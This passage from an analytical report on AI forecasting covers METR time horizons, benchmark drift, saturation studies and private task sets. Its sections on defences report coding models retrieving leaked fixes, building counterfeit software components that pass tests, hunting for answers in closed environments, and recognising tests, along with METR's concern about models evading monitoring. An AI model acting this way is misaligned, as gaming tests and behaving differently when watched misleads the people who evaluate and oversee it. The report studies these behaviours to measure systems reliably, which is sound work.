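Counting the runs as failures underestimates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for tasks it may be unable to solve. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to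 believe.

Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether the model's time horizon would exceed 24 hours. The answer would be no under METR's usual rule and yes under the other two. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. The resolution criteria therefore need to specify how cheating runs count and what happens if the organisation that publishes a number also says it is unreliable.

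The same reading applies to Cursor's figures for Opus 4.8. The score is 87.1% if retrieved fixes count as successes and about 32% if they count as failures. Rerunning the tasks without the leaks gives 73.0%, which is much better evidence of what the model can do by itself.

### Defences and their limits

Closing the test environment is the most direct defence against retrieved answers. Dan and colleagues removed the project's later history, blocked network access except the connection to the model, and graded each patch on a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy was necessary because some systems that couldn't download a software component made a counterfeit one, and their solutions passed in the original environment but failed in the clean one. A counterfeit inside the patch itself could still pass, and restricting the network doesn't remove what a model memorized in training. Private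 tasks are the usual defence against memorization.

Closing the environment also makes the test less like real work. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation without web access and notes that some issues link to pages or images the system can't see. Adams and colleagues point out that some benchmarks need the internet and that searching it is part of an engineer's job. In one of their runs, a model found a published solution to a similar problem and drew on it without copying it, and they were unwilling to dismiss this as cheating.

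Auditing transcripts means leaving web access on and checking for misuse afterwards. But Adams and colleagues point out that an automated judge catches only the kinds of cheating its designers already know about. They also told their model not to copy solutions, which reduced copying but did not end it. After an audit, evaluators still have to decide how to score the flagged runs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* fails any otherwise successful run that used forbidden history commands. Such a strict rule is easy to apply, but Cursor's results suggest that many such runs would have succeeded anyway.

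A model may also have a clean transcript in one setting but not in another. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks in a closed environment with no answer to find, and nearly all the models searched for one, mostly on the harder tasks. The exception was Opus 4.8, whose only flagged search looked to Gui like ordinary engineering. The same model retrieved fixes in most of Cursor's runs. Gui's models could read the code but not change it, and the harness and instructions differed from Cursor's, so it is hard to know which result better predicts how the model would behave on a new test.

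When a third party runs a benchmark, the developer doesn't choose the harness or the number of attempts. The scores aren't always lower than the developer's. CAIS measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 56.7% on SWE-bench Pro, while Anthropic reported 53.4%. Leaks in a benchmark can still affect an outside tester's results, and CAIS warns that official copies of SWE-bench Pro may remain vulnerable and that more powerful models may get around its own fixes. Outside testers may also depend on the developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions but acknowledges that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

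Ganhotra's proposed norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", would let outsiders check more of this. He wants each score to come with audit results, leak checks, a list of the unstated details that the tests require, and an account of the remaining uncertainty. He would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's audits fell short of it because the company published its findings without saying which tasks it had judged faulty. But the norm is voluntary, and disclosure doesn't correct a score. If a question resolves on the headline score, any inflation will still affect the result unless the question's rules specify the cleaner figure.

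None of these defences fully deals with models that recognise a test. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The test environment contained a newer version of jq, in which the bug didn't appear. The model inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. Gui and METR also found models reasoning about the test they were in. A model that recognises a test may behave differently there than at work, even with every leak closed and nothing suspicious in the transcript. METR worries that further training could make models better at evading monitoring rather than better behaved. It says a test before release can't rule this out, because checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

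## Drift: when the measure or its meaning changes

In December 2025, METR first published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, of 4 hours 49 minutes. Six weeks later, METR (2026) put it at 5 hours 20 minutes. The model was the same, but METR had changed the tasks. This is an example of drift, a change over time in the measuring instrument, in the target, or in the link between them.

Instrument drift means that the same system would score differently under the new version of the measure. Evaluators can test for it by running a few systems several times on each version and checking whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain.

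Target drift occurs when people change what they mean by the outcome. A few years ago, most people would have described software engineering as writing and fixing code. Once agents write most of the code, an engineer's job is largely to decide what the software should do and to check the agents' work. A forecast that AI would do most software engineering by 2027 could then be true under the old definition and false under the new one. One way to test for this is to apply both definitions to the same description of who does what at a real company. If the answers differ, the target has moved, and repairing the benchmark won't help.

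In link drift, the measure and the target both stay the same, but the measure stops predicting the target. A forecaster can test for this by giving the same real work to two systems from different years that have the same score. If the newer one does worse, the score has come to mean less. A constant gap between the score and real performance isn't drift. METR's *Notes* include a finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified fixes that pass the tests, but a forecaster can allow for that as long as the share stays about the same.

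### METR's revisions

METR (2026) explains how it calculates a time horizon in a March post by Alexander Barry. The suite has about 230 tasks, and METR has an estimate of the time t that a skilled human needs for each one. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model's horizon can therefore change when METR changes the tasks, the human times, the harness or the way it fits the curve.

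In January 2026, with version 1.1, METR changed the first three. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed humans on only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute. These are some of the old and new horizons:

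| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software to measure the effect of the software alone. Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes with the old software to 270 with the new, so its later rise to 320 came with the new tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. METR attributes most of the overall revision to the new tasks and to chance.

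Growth looked faster because the estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but considers the better suite worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

Most of the faster growth reported in the blog post *METR Time Horizons* comes from starting the trend later, and little of it from the new tasks. The post treats faster progress as the most relevant news in the update, and contrasts growth of about 10 times a year with about 3 times a year before 2024. The old task suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, or about 10 times a year.

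On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its curve-fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves and so made every model's curve too flat. Because a strong model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made the model's horizon too long. METR reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October, puts Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, close to its original estimate.

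The March correction fixed an error, while the January revision changed what METR was measuring. A forecaster might want to accept the first kind of change and refuse the second, but the line between them isn't always clear, because several ways of fitting the curve are reasonable. Barry found that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the data at the time, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Nearly all of that difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.) When he altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a better record on easy tasks makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit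 uses the same steepness for every model. METR could adopt that method for good reasons, and by Barry's figures it would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, to a little over 8 hours.

### The November 2026 update

METR (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its progress report for February. In May, it warned on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tracker's August copy lists recent models with no time horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

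On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks far longer than those in the original suite and others that are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

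Tasks that need judgement are closer to what people want to know about the automation of AI research, now that models do so much of the coding. But the original horizon plot covered self-contained tasks that a computer could grade. If a later horizon includes tasks that need judgement, extending the old line through the new points joins two different quantities.

### When a revision changes the answer

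The answer to "Does Claude Opus 4.5 have a 50% time horizon of at least five hours?" was no in December 2025, yes after the January revision, and no again after the March correction. METR's original 95% range for the model ran from 110 minutes to about 21 hours, so the answer was bound to depend on details of the method.

A question about growth is safer from revisions that multiply every horizon by the same factor, because they leave the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which could also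 change the doubling time.

This protection fails if a revision affects old and recent models differently, as version 1.1 did. Suppose the best horizon reaches 24 hours in November 2026, a year after the release of Opus 4.5. Counting from 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, the horizon would have doubled every 5.2 months. Counting from 320 minutes, it would have doubled every 5.5 months, which falls in a different range on Manifold. The actual Manifold question is based on a line fitted through all the record-setting models of the preceding 12 months, so one revised value would usually matter less than in this example.

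A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long tasks take humans with how difficult they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises much more steeply. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The nearly flat range may also help explain why the two GPT-4 values fell so far in January, since a small change in success rate there can change a horizon a lot.

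Forecasts made outside prediction markets have the same problem, and often have no rules for resolving it. On 14 January 2026, two weeks before version 1.1, Ajeya Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative after METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February. She didn't take METR's estimate literally, because the suite has few long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses. Most of her forecast's probability lay above 16 hours, where version 1.1 is unreliable. Scoring the forecast properly will require a newer suite and a decision about how its hours compare with the old ones.

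### Has the link to real work drifted?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts built on METR's measure increasingly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By this estimate, agents in October still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR had put the 50% horizon of a model from February at 12 hours.

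That large gap doesn't by itself show drift. Showing drift would require METR's horizons for OpenAI's models in both March and October, and METR's suite couldn't give reliable values that high. Naam instead compares the internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart and with the *AI 2027* scenario. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than either predicted. This is good evidence against the extrapolations, but it doesn't establish whether a measured horizon now predicts less about real work than it used to, or whether measured horizons would also have fallen short of the extrapolations. The mix of work may also have changed, since researchers who trust their agents more are likely to give them harder tasks. OpenAI's success rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models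 to users.

Resolution criteria can't do much about link drift. A question about an indicator will still resolve correctly on the published number, even if the number has become a poor guide to the target.

### What the 2026 questions provide for

Question writers can plan for changes in the measure. The 2026 AI Digest survey does so in its questions on METR's doubling time and on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 37 benchmarks. Both questions close on 31 December 2026.

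Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* starts from the latest official scores, even if Epoch AI has changed its method, rescaled the scores or updated the set of benchmarks. Anyone can look up the answer, and it reflects any corrections Epoch AI has made. But forecasters are also betting on Epoch AI's future choices of method. Most of the answer ranges are five points wide, so a modest rescaling could move the result into the next range without any change in the models.

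The METR question accepts a successor suite, so it remains usable when models outgrow the old tasks, but it loses some continuity in what it measures. Tasks of the same length must be comparably difficult in both suites, which is hard to check for the longest tasks, where it matters. One could give a model the two-hour tasks from both suites and compare the results, but version 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours to compare with the new ones. There is reason to expect the open-ended tasks to differ in difficulty, because METR found in its original study that agents do worse on messier work. Lifland will have to decide whether the November suite qualifies.

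If it doesn't, the question falls back on a measure with few recent readings. One trader on Manifold calculated that if METR published nothing after Opus 4.6, the rules would still give an answer of 3.7 months. But that figure would come from models released in the year before Opus 4.6 and contain almost no information about 2026.

Both questions also let the resolver include a model released in 2026 but evaluated later. This helps with slow measurements, since METR needs at least one or two weeks per model and skips some. However, the result may not be final on 31 December, and a late evaluation might use yet another version of the test.

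If the meaning of the Epoch scores changes, the resolver may adjust them to match the scale in use at the time of the question. This keeps the question about what forecasters thought they were predicting, but outsiders can no longer look up the answer, and two careful resolvers might adjust differently. METR's January revision shows how hard adjustment can be. Converting a version 1.0 horizon to version 1.1 means multiplying by 1.55 for GPT-5 but by 0.42 for the later GPT-4, so no single conversion factor works.

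The resolver could instead declare the Epoch question ambiguous, which normally means annulling it. Forecasters then aren't rewarded or penalized based on a number that no longer measures what they forecast, but their forecasts go unscored. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that the forecasting site Metaculus annuls roughly 8% of its questions, and estimates a rate of about 4% for a set that FutureSearch generated automatically. It also says that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions, so a short survey can't easily spare any.

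Annulment can bias the record as well. METR's readings became unreliable because the models were too good for its tasks. Annulling a question for that reason throws out a case where people who expected fast progress would probably have done well. A trader on Manifold raised the possibility of ruling out the answers that are clearly too low and dividing the payout among the rest. That would keep the part of the result everyone can agree on, though someone would still have to decide how to divide the payout.

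Another approach is to name a fixed version in the question, as the 2025 survey did for Cybench. This is practical for a change like the March correction, because METR publishes its data and analysis code, so anyone could repeat the old calculation. It works for a change of tasks only while METR keeps running the old ones, since about 85% of them are private. The rules could name a version, accept corrections of errors, and move to a successor only if the publisher has measured several of the same recent models on both. This condition is realistic, since METR re-estimated 14 models in January. Annulment would then be needed only if the publisher has stopped running the old version and no such overlap exists.

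## How long past coding indicators lasted, and why

Anyone choosing an indicator for a question that closes in two years needs to know roughly how long indicators last. An indicator's useful life is how long changes in it still affect a well-informed person's view of the target. The score can keep rising after that. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and 97.0% at the start of September. It rose 16 points in about six months, compared with six points in the six months before. But OpenAI had already concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, so the faster rise was weak evidence of faster progress.

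### Dating the start and the end

A benchmark's useful life normally begins when it is published with scores for current systems. If every system scores zero, its useful life begins later, because scores that stay at zero can't show whether progress is slow or fast. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best systems start between 0.1% and 10%. It also reports a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, to write tasks so hard that systems could become three times better and still score zero. Such a test might last longer, but its useful life would start on an unknown date, possibly after the question has closed.

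The end of an indicator's useful life is harder to date. Sometimes the leading scores bunch together, and sometimes the publisher or a prominent user withdraws the measure or says its values are no longer reliable. These public signs usually come after the indicator has failed. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had been slow for six months before OpenAI's announcement, so one could reasonably put its end in the summer of 2025. The end also depends on what the indicator is meant to measure, since SWE-bench Verified can still show how cheap it has become to fix a bug.

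The table below uses the dates of public signs and takes the automation of software work and AI research as the target. HumanEval can only be given a rough end date. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of rapid saturation and cites a 2024 report. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, with new ones added over time. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* now lists it as archived, with the top five models scoring between 88.7% and 90.5% on 1 September 2026. The table also includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for comparison, using dates from Greg Burnham on Epoch AI's podcast.

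| Indicator | Start | End | Useful life | Main reason for failure | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2021 | By 2024 | Up to 3 years | Saturation | Fixed public set of short problems |
| Contest ratings | No clear date | Still in use | Unknown | Weak link to engineering work | New problems at each contest, no fixed maximum |
| LiveCodeBench | 2024 | By September 2026 | About 2 years | Saturation | Renewed set of contest problems |
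| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | Faulty tests, contamination | Fixed public set, screened by engineers |
| METR's time horizon | March 2025 | May 2026, for values above 16 hours | 14 months | Too few long tasks | Mostly private tasks of very different lengths |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 2025 | Still in use | Unknown | None yet | Renewed contest problems, scored as a rating |
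| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 months | Faulty tests, retrieved fixes | Fixed public set of longer tasks |
| GPQA (science) | Late 2023 | Winter 2025 | About 2 years | Saturation | Questions written and checked by experts |

Other people would choose some of these dates differently. Vals AI kept testing new models on SWE-bench Verified for months after OpenAI stopped, and Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro a few weeks before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. METR's measure continues with newer tasks, so only the version that forecasters had been using reached its limit.

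The coding benchmarks seem to have been failing faster, but AI has also been improving faster. METR's time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. At those rates, it doubled about five times during both HumanEval's three years and SWE-bench Verified's 18 months, so the newer benchmark lasted half as long but through roughly as much progress. The horizon doubled between six and seven times while GPQA lasted, about four times for METR's own suite and fewer than three times for SWE-bench Pro. These figures are rough, because the benchmarks' end dates are uncertain and METR measured the horizons of early models poorly. Still, they suggest that GPQA lasted well given the pace of progress, and that SWE-bench Pro did badly even allowing for that pace.

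### A study of 60 benchmarks

Eight cases are too few to show which features of a benchmark matter. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks, most of them not about coding. They began with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules, public documentation and recent results for several models. They then added benchmarks of kinds that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual ones.

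For each benchmark, they calculated an index of how closely the leading models are bunched. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth-best and n the number of tasks:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is Akhtar and colleagues' estimate of the standard error of the gap between first and fifth place, and R is the gap divided by SE. S is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. They call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, and very high when S is at least 0.9.

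Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The mathematics benchmark Math-500 scored 0.92, because its top five models were all between 98.2% and 99.2%. LiveCodeBench scored 0.77. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, scored only 0.22, with its first- and fifth-place models 11.4 points apart.

A benchmark can have a high index value before models have mastered its tasks. LiveBench, a regularly updated general benchmark, had a value of 0.99 although its leading models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and note that a new kind of model can separate the leaders again. They reserve "saturation" for bunching near the highest achievable score. Because they have no independent estimate of that limit, they use the best score so far, and the index can't distinguish stagnation from saturation.

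The researchers then looked for properties associated with high values of the index S. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but this difference was not statistically significant by itself. When they put all the properties into one statistical model, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent effects. S tended to be higher for older benchmarks and lower for those with more tasks. Popularity explained little once they had allowed for age, whether measured by citations or by appearances in developers' reports.

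Several supposed safeguards made no detectable difference. The 31 benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as the 28 with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. The researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data. But benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of comparable age.

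### How far the findings hold

The count of 29 depends heavily on an unusual formula for the standard error. The usual formula divides by n, the number of tasks, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, which treats a test of 500 tasks as if it had about 22. They did this because some benchmarks in their sample have hundreds of thousands of tasks, and the usual formula would make even tiny score gaps on those look decisive.

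For a test of ordinary size, the choice between √n and n can reverse the conclusion. If the best model scores 80.9% on 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 75.0%, using √n gives a gap of 0.48 standard errors and an S of about 0.80, or "high". Using n gives a gap of 2.26 standard errors, which is significant at the 95% level, and an S of about 0.006, or "very low". On Math-500, the same change lowers S from 0.92 to 0.14, although the leaders remain statistically tied because their gap is only 1.4 standard errors by the usual formula.

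When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full test size, the order of the benchmarks changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same category. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

There is a case for some reduction in n, because Miller found that related questions can make the true standard error about three times what the simple formula gives. That factor would put S in the example above at about 0.57, between the two extremes. But replacing n with its square root raises the standard error by a factor of 4.7 for 500 tasks, and that factor grows with the size of the test whether or not the tasks are related. The index also doesn't account for comparing models task by task, which would reduce the error.

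The finding about test size is partly built into the formula. With the same scores of 80.9% and 75.0%, S would be 0.90 on a test of 100 tasks and 0.36 on a test of 10,000. Larger benchmarks therefore get lower values even when their leading models are equally far apart, so the study adds little evidence that large benchmarks stay informative for longer.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that secrecy has no effect. If private benchmarks were as likely to be saturated as the rest, all four would avoid saturation by chance about 7% of the time, since (31/60)⁴ is about 0.07. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for significance. The index is also a poor way to detect the benefits of secrecy. If some developers' models have memorized a public test and others haven't, the gap between their scores can widen,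 which lowers S and makes the leaked benchmark look less saturated.

A benchmark's age is hard to interpret because the pace of progress has changed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* observes that older image benchmarks such as MNIST and ImageNet drove research for years, while the cycle now takes months. A benchmark from 2019 and one from 2023 both went through the same rapid gains after 2024, but the older one's extra years came when progress was slow, which may be why the difference between age groups is so small.

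The sample is also biased toward durable benchmarks, because a benchmark needed recent results to be included, and old ones that developers had abandoned as too easy were likely to drop out. The study looks at each benchmark at only one point in time, so it doesn't show how long any of them took to saturate. For a forecaster, the rate among young benchmarks may be the most useful figure. Even on a generous reading of that rate, a benchmark less than two years old is at considerable risk of saturation.

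The evidence that expert-written benchmarks last longer is suggestive. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, which the researchers say limits what they can conclude. They name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an expert-made benchmark that remained unsaturated. But in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, verified a score of 97.5% on the first version.

### Which properties helped

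A wide range of task difficulty is one of the best-supported explanations for why some indicators lasted longer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains this with a simple model in which easy tasks stop providing information first as systems improve. If every leading system solves the same 450 tasks out of 500, only the other 50 can distinguish between them. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer less than an hour, so models became able to solve much of the set at about the same time. METR's tasks range from very short ones to ones that take many hours, so the same scale could describe both GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, a 200-fold difference.

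But METR's suite reached its limit within 14 months because it had few long tasks. Easy tasks help measure weaker and older models, but only the hardest ones keep a benchmark useful for longer. Epoch AI had similar trouble with MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program. Tom Adamczewski, who develops it, said that many tasks from the project's early phase were saturated before release. The best systems in his experiments still could not rebuild the hardest programs, which have around 100,000 lines of code, although he guessed that a larger computing budget might be enough.

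More tasks make scores more precise, but there is no sign in these cases that they make a benchmark last longer. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks and SWE-bench Verified has 500, yet Pro lasted only a little over half as long. LiveCodeBench has about 1,000 tasks by Akhtar and colleagues' count. If the version Vals AI ran is about the same size, the September scores give an S of 0.94, up from 0.77 in the study. The top five scores are statistically tied by the usual formula too. Adding tasks of the same difficulty would separate them a little better but wouldn't leave much more room for progress.

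GPQA is the best evidence for having experts write the questions. Burnham says that specialists reviewed one another's questions and tried those from other fields, which confirmed, for example, that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. Scores jumped when OpenAI's o1 model introduced a new style of reasoning, but GPQA still wasn't saturated, while some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks were. He also says it cost more to make than most benchmarks. Similar benchmarks are likely to become more expensive because, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling*, people who write really hard tasks must work near the limit of human ability in their field and predict what will remain difficult for AI.

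Having experts write the tasks could also prevent the faults that ended both SWE-bench versions. OpenAI traces many of those faults to reusing material written for another purpose. Maintainers write tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with the person who made it, and have no reason to allow for every other correct solution. Engineers screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but didn't write them, and many of the faults remained. OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. But benchmarks written by experts can also saturate quickly. The host of Epoch AI's podcast said that FrontierMath, which experts wrote, was nearing saturation after a year or two.

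LiveCodeBench and LiveBench both add new material, but their leaders still ended up closely bunched. New problems protect against memorized answers, but a model that has learned to solve contest problems will solve next month's as well. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates, arguing that a changing test is harder to optimise for, and they mention sets to which people keep adding questions that current models get wrong. Adding such questions makes a test harder as well as newer, but it may not delay saturation for long. METR's suite reached its limit less than four months after an update that more than doubled the number of very long tasks. Adding harder tasks also causes drift, as METR's revisions did.

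Private tasks would have prevented the leaks that affected both SWE-bench versions. But METR's measure ran out of range even though about 85% of its tasks are private. FrontierMath is mostly private too. So secrecy seems worth having where leaks are the main danger, as with tasks taken from well-known projects, but it seems to help little as models improve.

None of the cases shows that a benchmark lasts longer when outsiders run it. When CAIS ran SWE-bench Pro, it found and fixed problems in the testing framework, which improved the scores but didn't repair the tasks. Outside testers can, however, make it easier to notice when a benchmark stops being useful. Epoch AI still publishes results for SWE-bench Verified but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It also notes that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so forecasters who fit a trend to its scores have to treat that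 month as a possible break.

A scale with no upper limit is useful only if its tasks stay hard enough to measure better models. LiveCodeBench Pro treats each model as a contestant on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and estimates its rating from the problems it solves. Ratings run from about 800 for a novice to about 3,800 for the best humans. On a scale of this kind, a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating, and every 400-point difference changes the odds tenfold. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that collects scores from other sources, puts GPT-5 at 2,176 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,887. A model rated 2,887 would solve a problem rated 3,500 about 3% of the time, so the hardest problems can still measure a lot of improvement.

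The rating formula doesn't cap ratings at 3,800, but people set contest problems for other people and have no reason to include ones that no human could solve. Once a model solves nearly every problem, its rating depends on the few hardest ones, just as a long time horizon depends on a few long tasks. A rating can also still distinguish between models while providing little information about the target. The hardest contest problems were still difficult for models after forecasters had turned to repository tasks.

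### Indicators that haven't failed yet

Two of the eight rows in the table have no end date, which makes a typical life hard to estimate. Leaving them out makes useful lives look shorter than they are, because these two may turn out to be the longest. Counting them as successes makes useful lives look longer. LiveCodeBench Pro has lasted since 2025, but its total life is not yet known. When it came out, the best model solved none of its hard problems without outside tools, so scores had plenty of room to rise. It has also had less time to fail than HumanEval or GPQA.

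The table also covers only well-known measures. A benchmark that models solve in its first month rarely becomes the subject of a forecasting question, so new benchmarks probably last less time on average than those in the table. The podcast's host had the impression that most last months and the really good ones last a year or two, which fits the cases here.

Holding up for a few months is weak evidence that an indicator will last. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when the benchmark was five months old and withdrew the recommendation when it was ten months old.

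## Private, held-out and renewed task sets

Scale AI kept more than 60% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks private. The audits and reports of leaked fixes that ended confidence in the benchmark all concerned the public tasks. But benchmark makers protect different things, and a design that prevents one failure may do nothing to prevent another, so this example alone does not show that forecasting questions should use private tasks.

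| Design | Failure it addresses | Failures it leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks with tests the model can't see while working | Code that fits only the visible tests | Memorized fixes, saturation | SWE-bench Verified |
| Wholly private tasks | Training on the tasks themselves | Memorized code if the source is public, saturation, faults outsiders can't find | SWE-bench Pro's held-out set |
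| Private tasks from company code | Memorized code and fixes | Saturation, faults outsiders can't find | SWE-bench Pro's commercial set |
| Tasks dated after a model's training data ends | Memorized answers | Answers found online during the test, drift, saturation | LiveCodeBench |
| Tasks newly written for the test | Answers that exist before the test does, tests made for another purpose | Leaks after publication, the writers' own mistakes | DeepSWE |
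| Tasks whose difficulty can keep rising | Saturation | Drift as harder tasks arrive, memorized code | MirrorCode |

### SWE-bench Pro's three sets

Deng and colleagues divided the benchmark's 1,865 tasks into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, the held-out set has 858 from 12 other open-source projects, and the commercial set has 276 from 18 private startup codebases. The held-out tasks resemble the public ones so that Scale AI can later check for overfitting. If a model did much better on the public tasks than on the held-out tasks, training aimed at the public set would be a likely reason.

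That comparison would be the most useful one for a forecaster, but Scale AI says on the public leaderboard for Deng and colleagues' benchmark that it won't publish held-out results there, though it does publish commercial scores. The 2025 figures below come from the original paper. The later commercial scores come from a September 2026 copy in Morph's guide to the benchmark. Morph sells access to coding models.

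| Model | Harness | Public | Commercial | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-agent | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-agent | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | SWE-agent | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | mini-SWE-agent | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
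| Muse Spark | mini-SWE-agent | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | mini-SWE-agent | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Every model does worse on the commercial set, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of company code, so the drop alone doesn't show that the public tasks leaked. Comparing how much each model loses is more informative, since harder code should hurt them all. GPT-5.4 loses 10.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. The margins of error on the two leaderboards imply a standard error of about 5 points for that difference, so it only just passes the usual 95% test. It is also the largest difference between any two of the four newer models, and picking the most extreme pair makes a chance result more likely.

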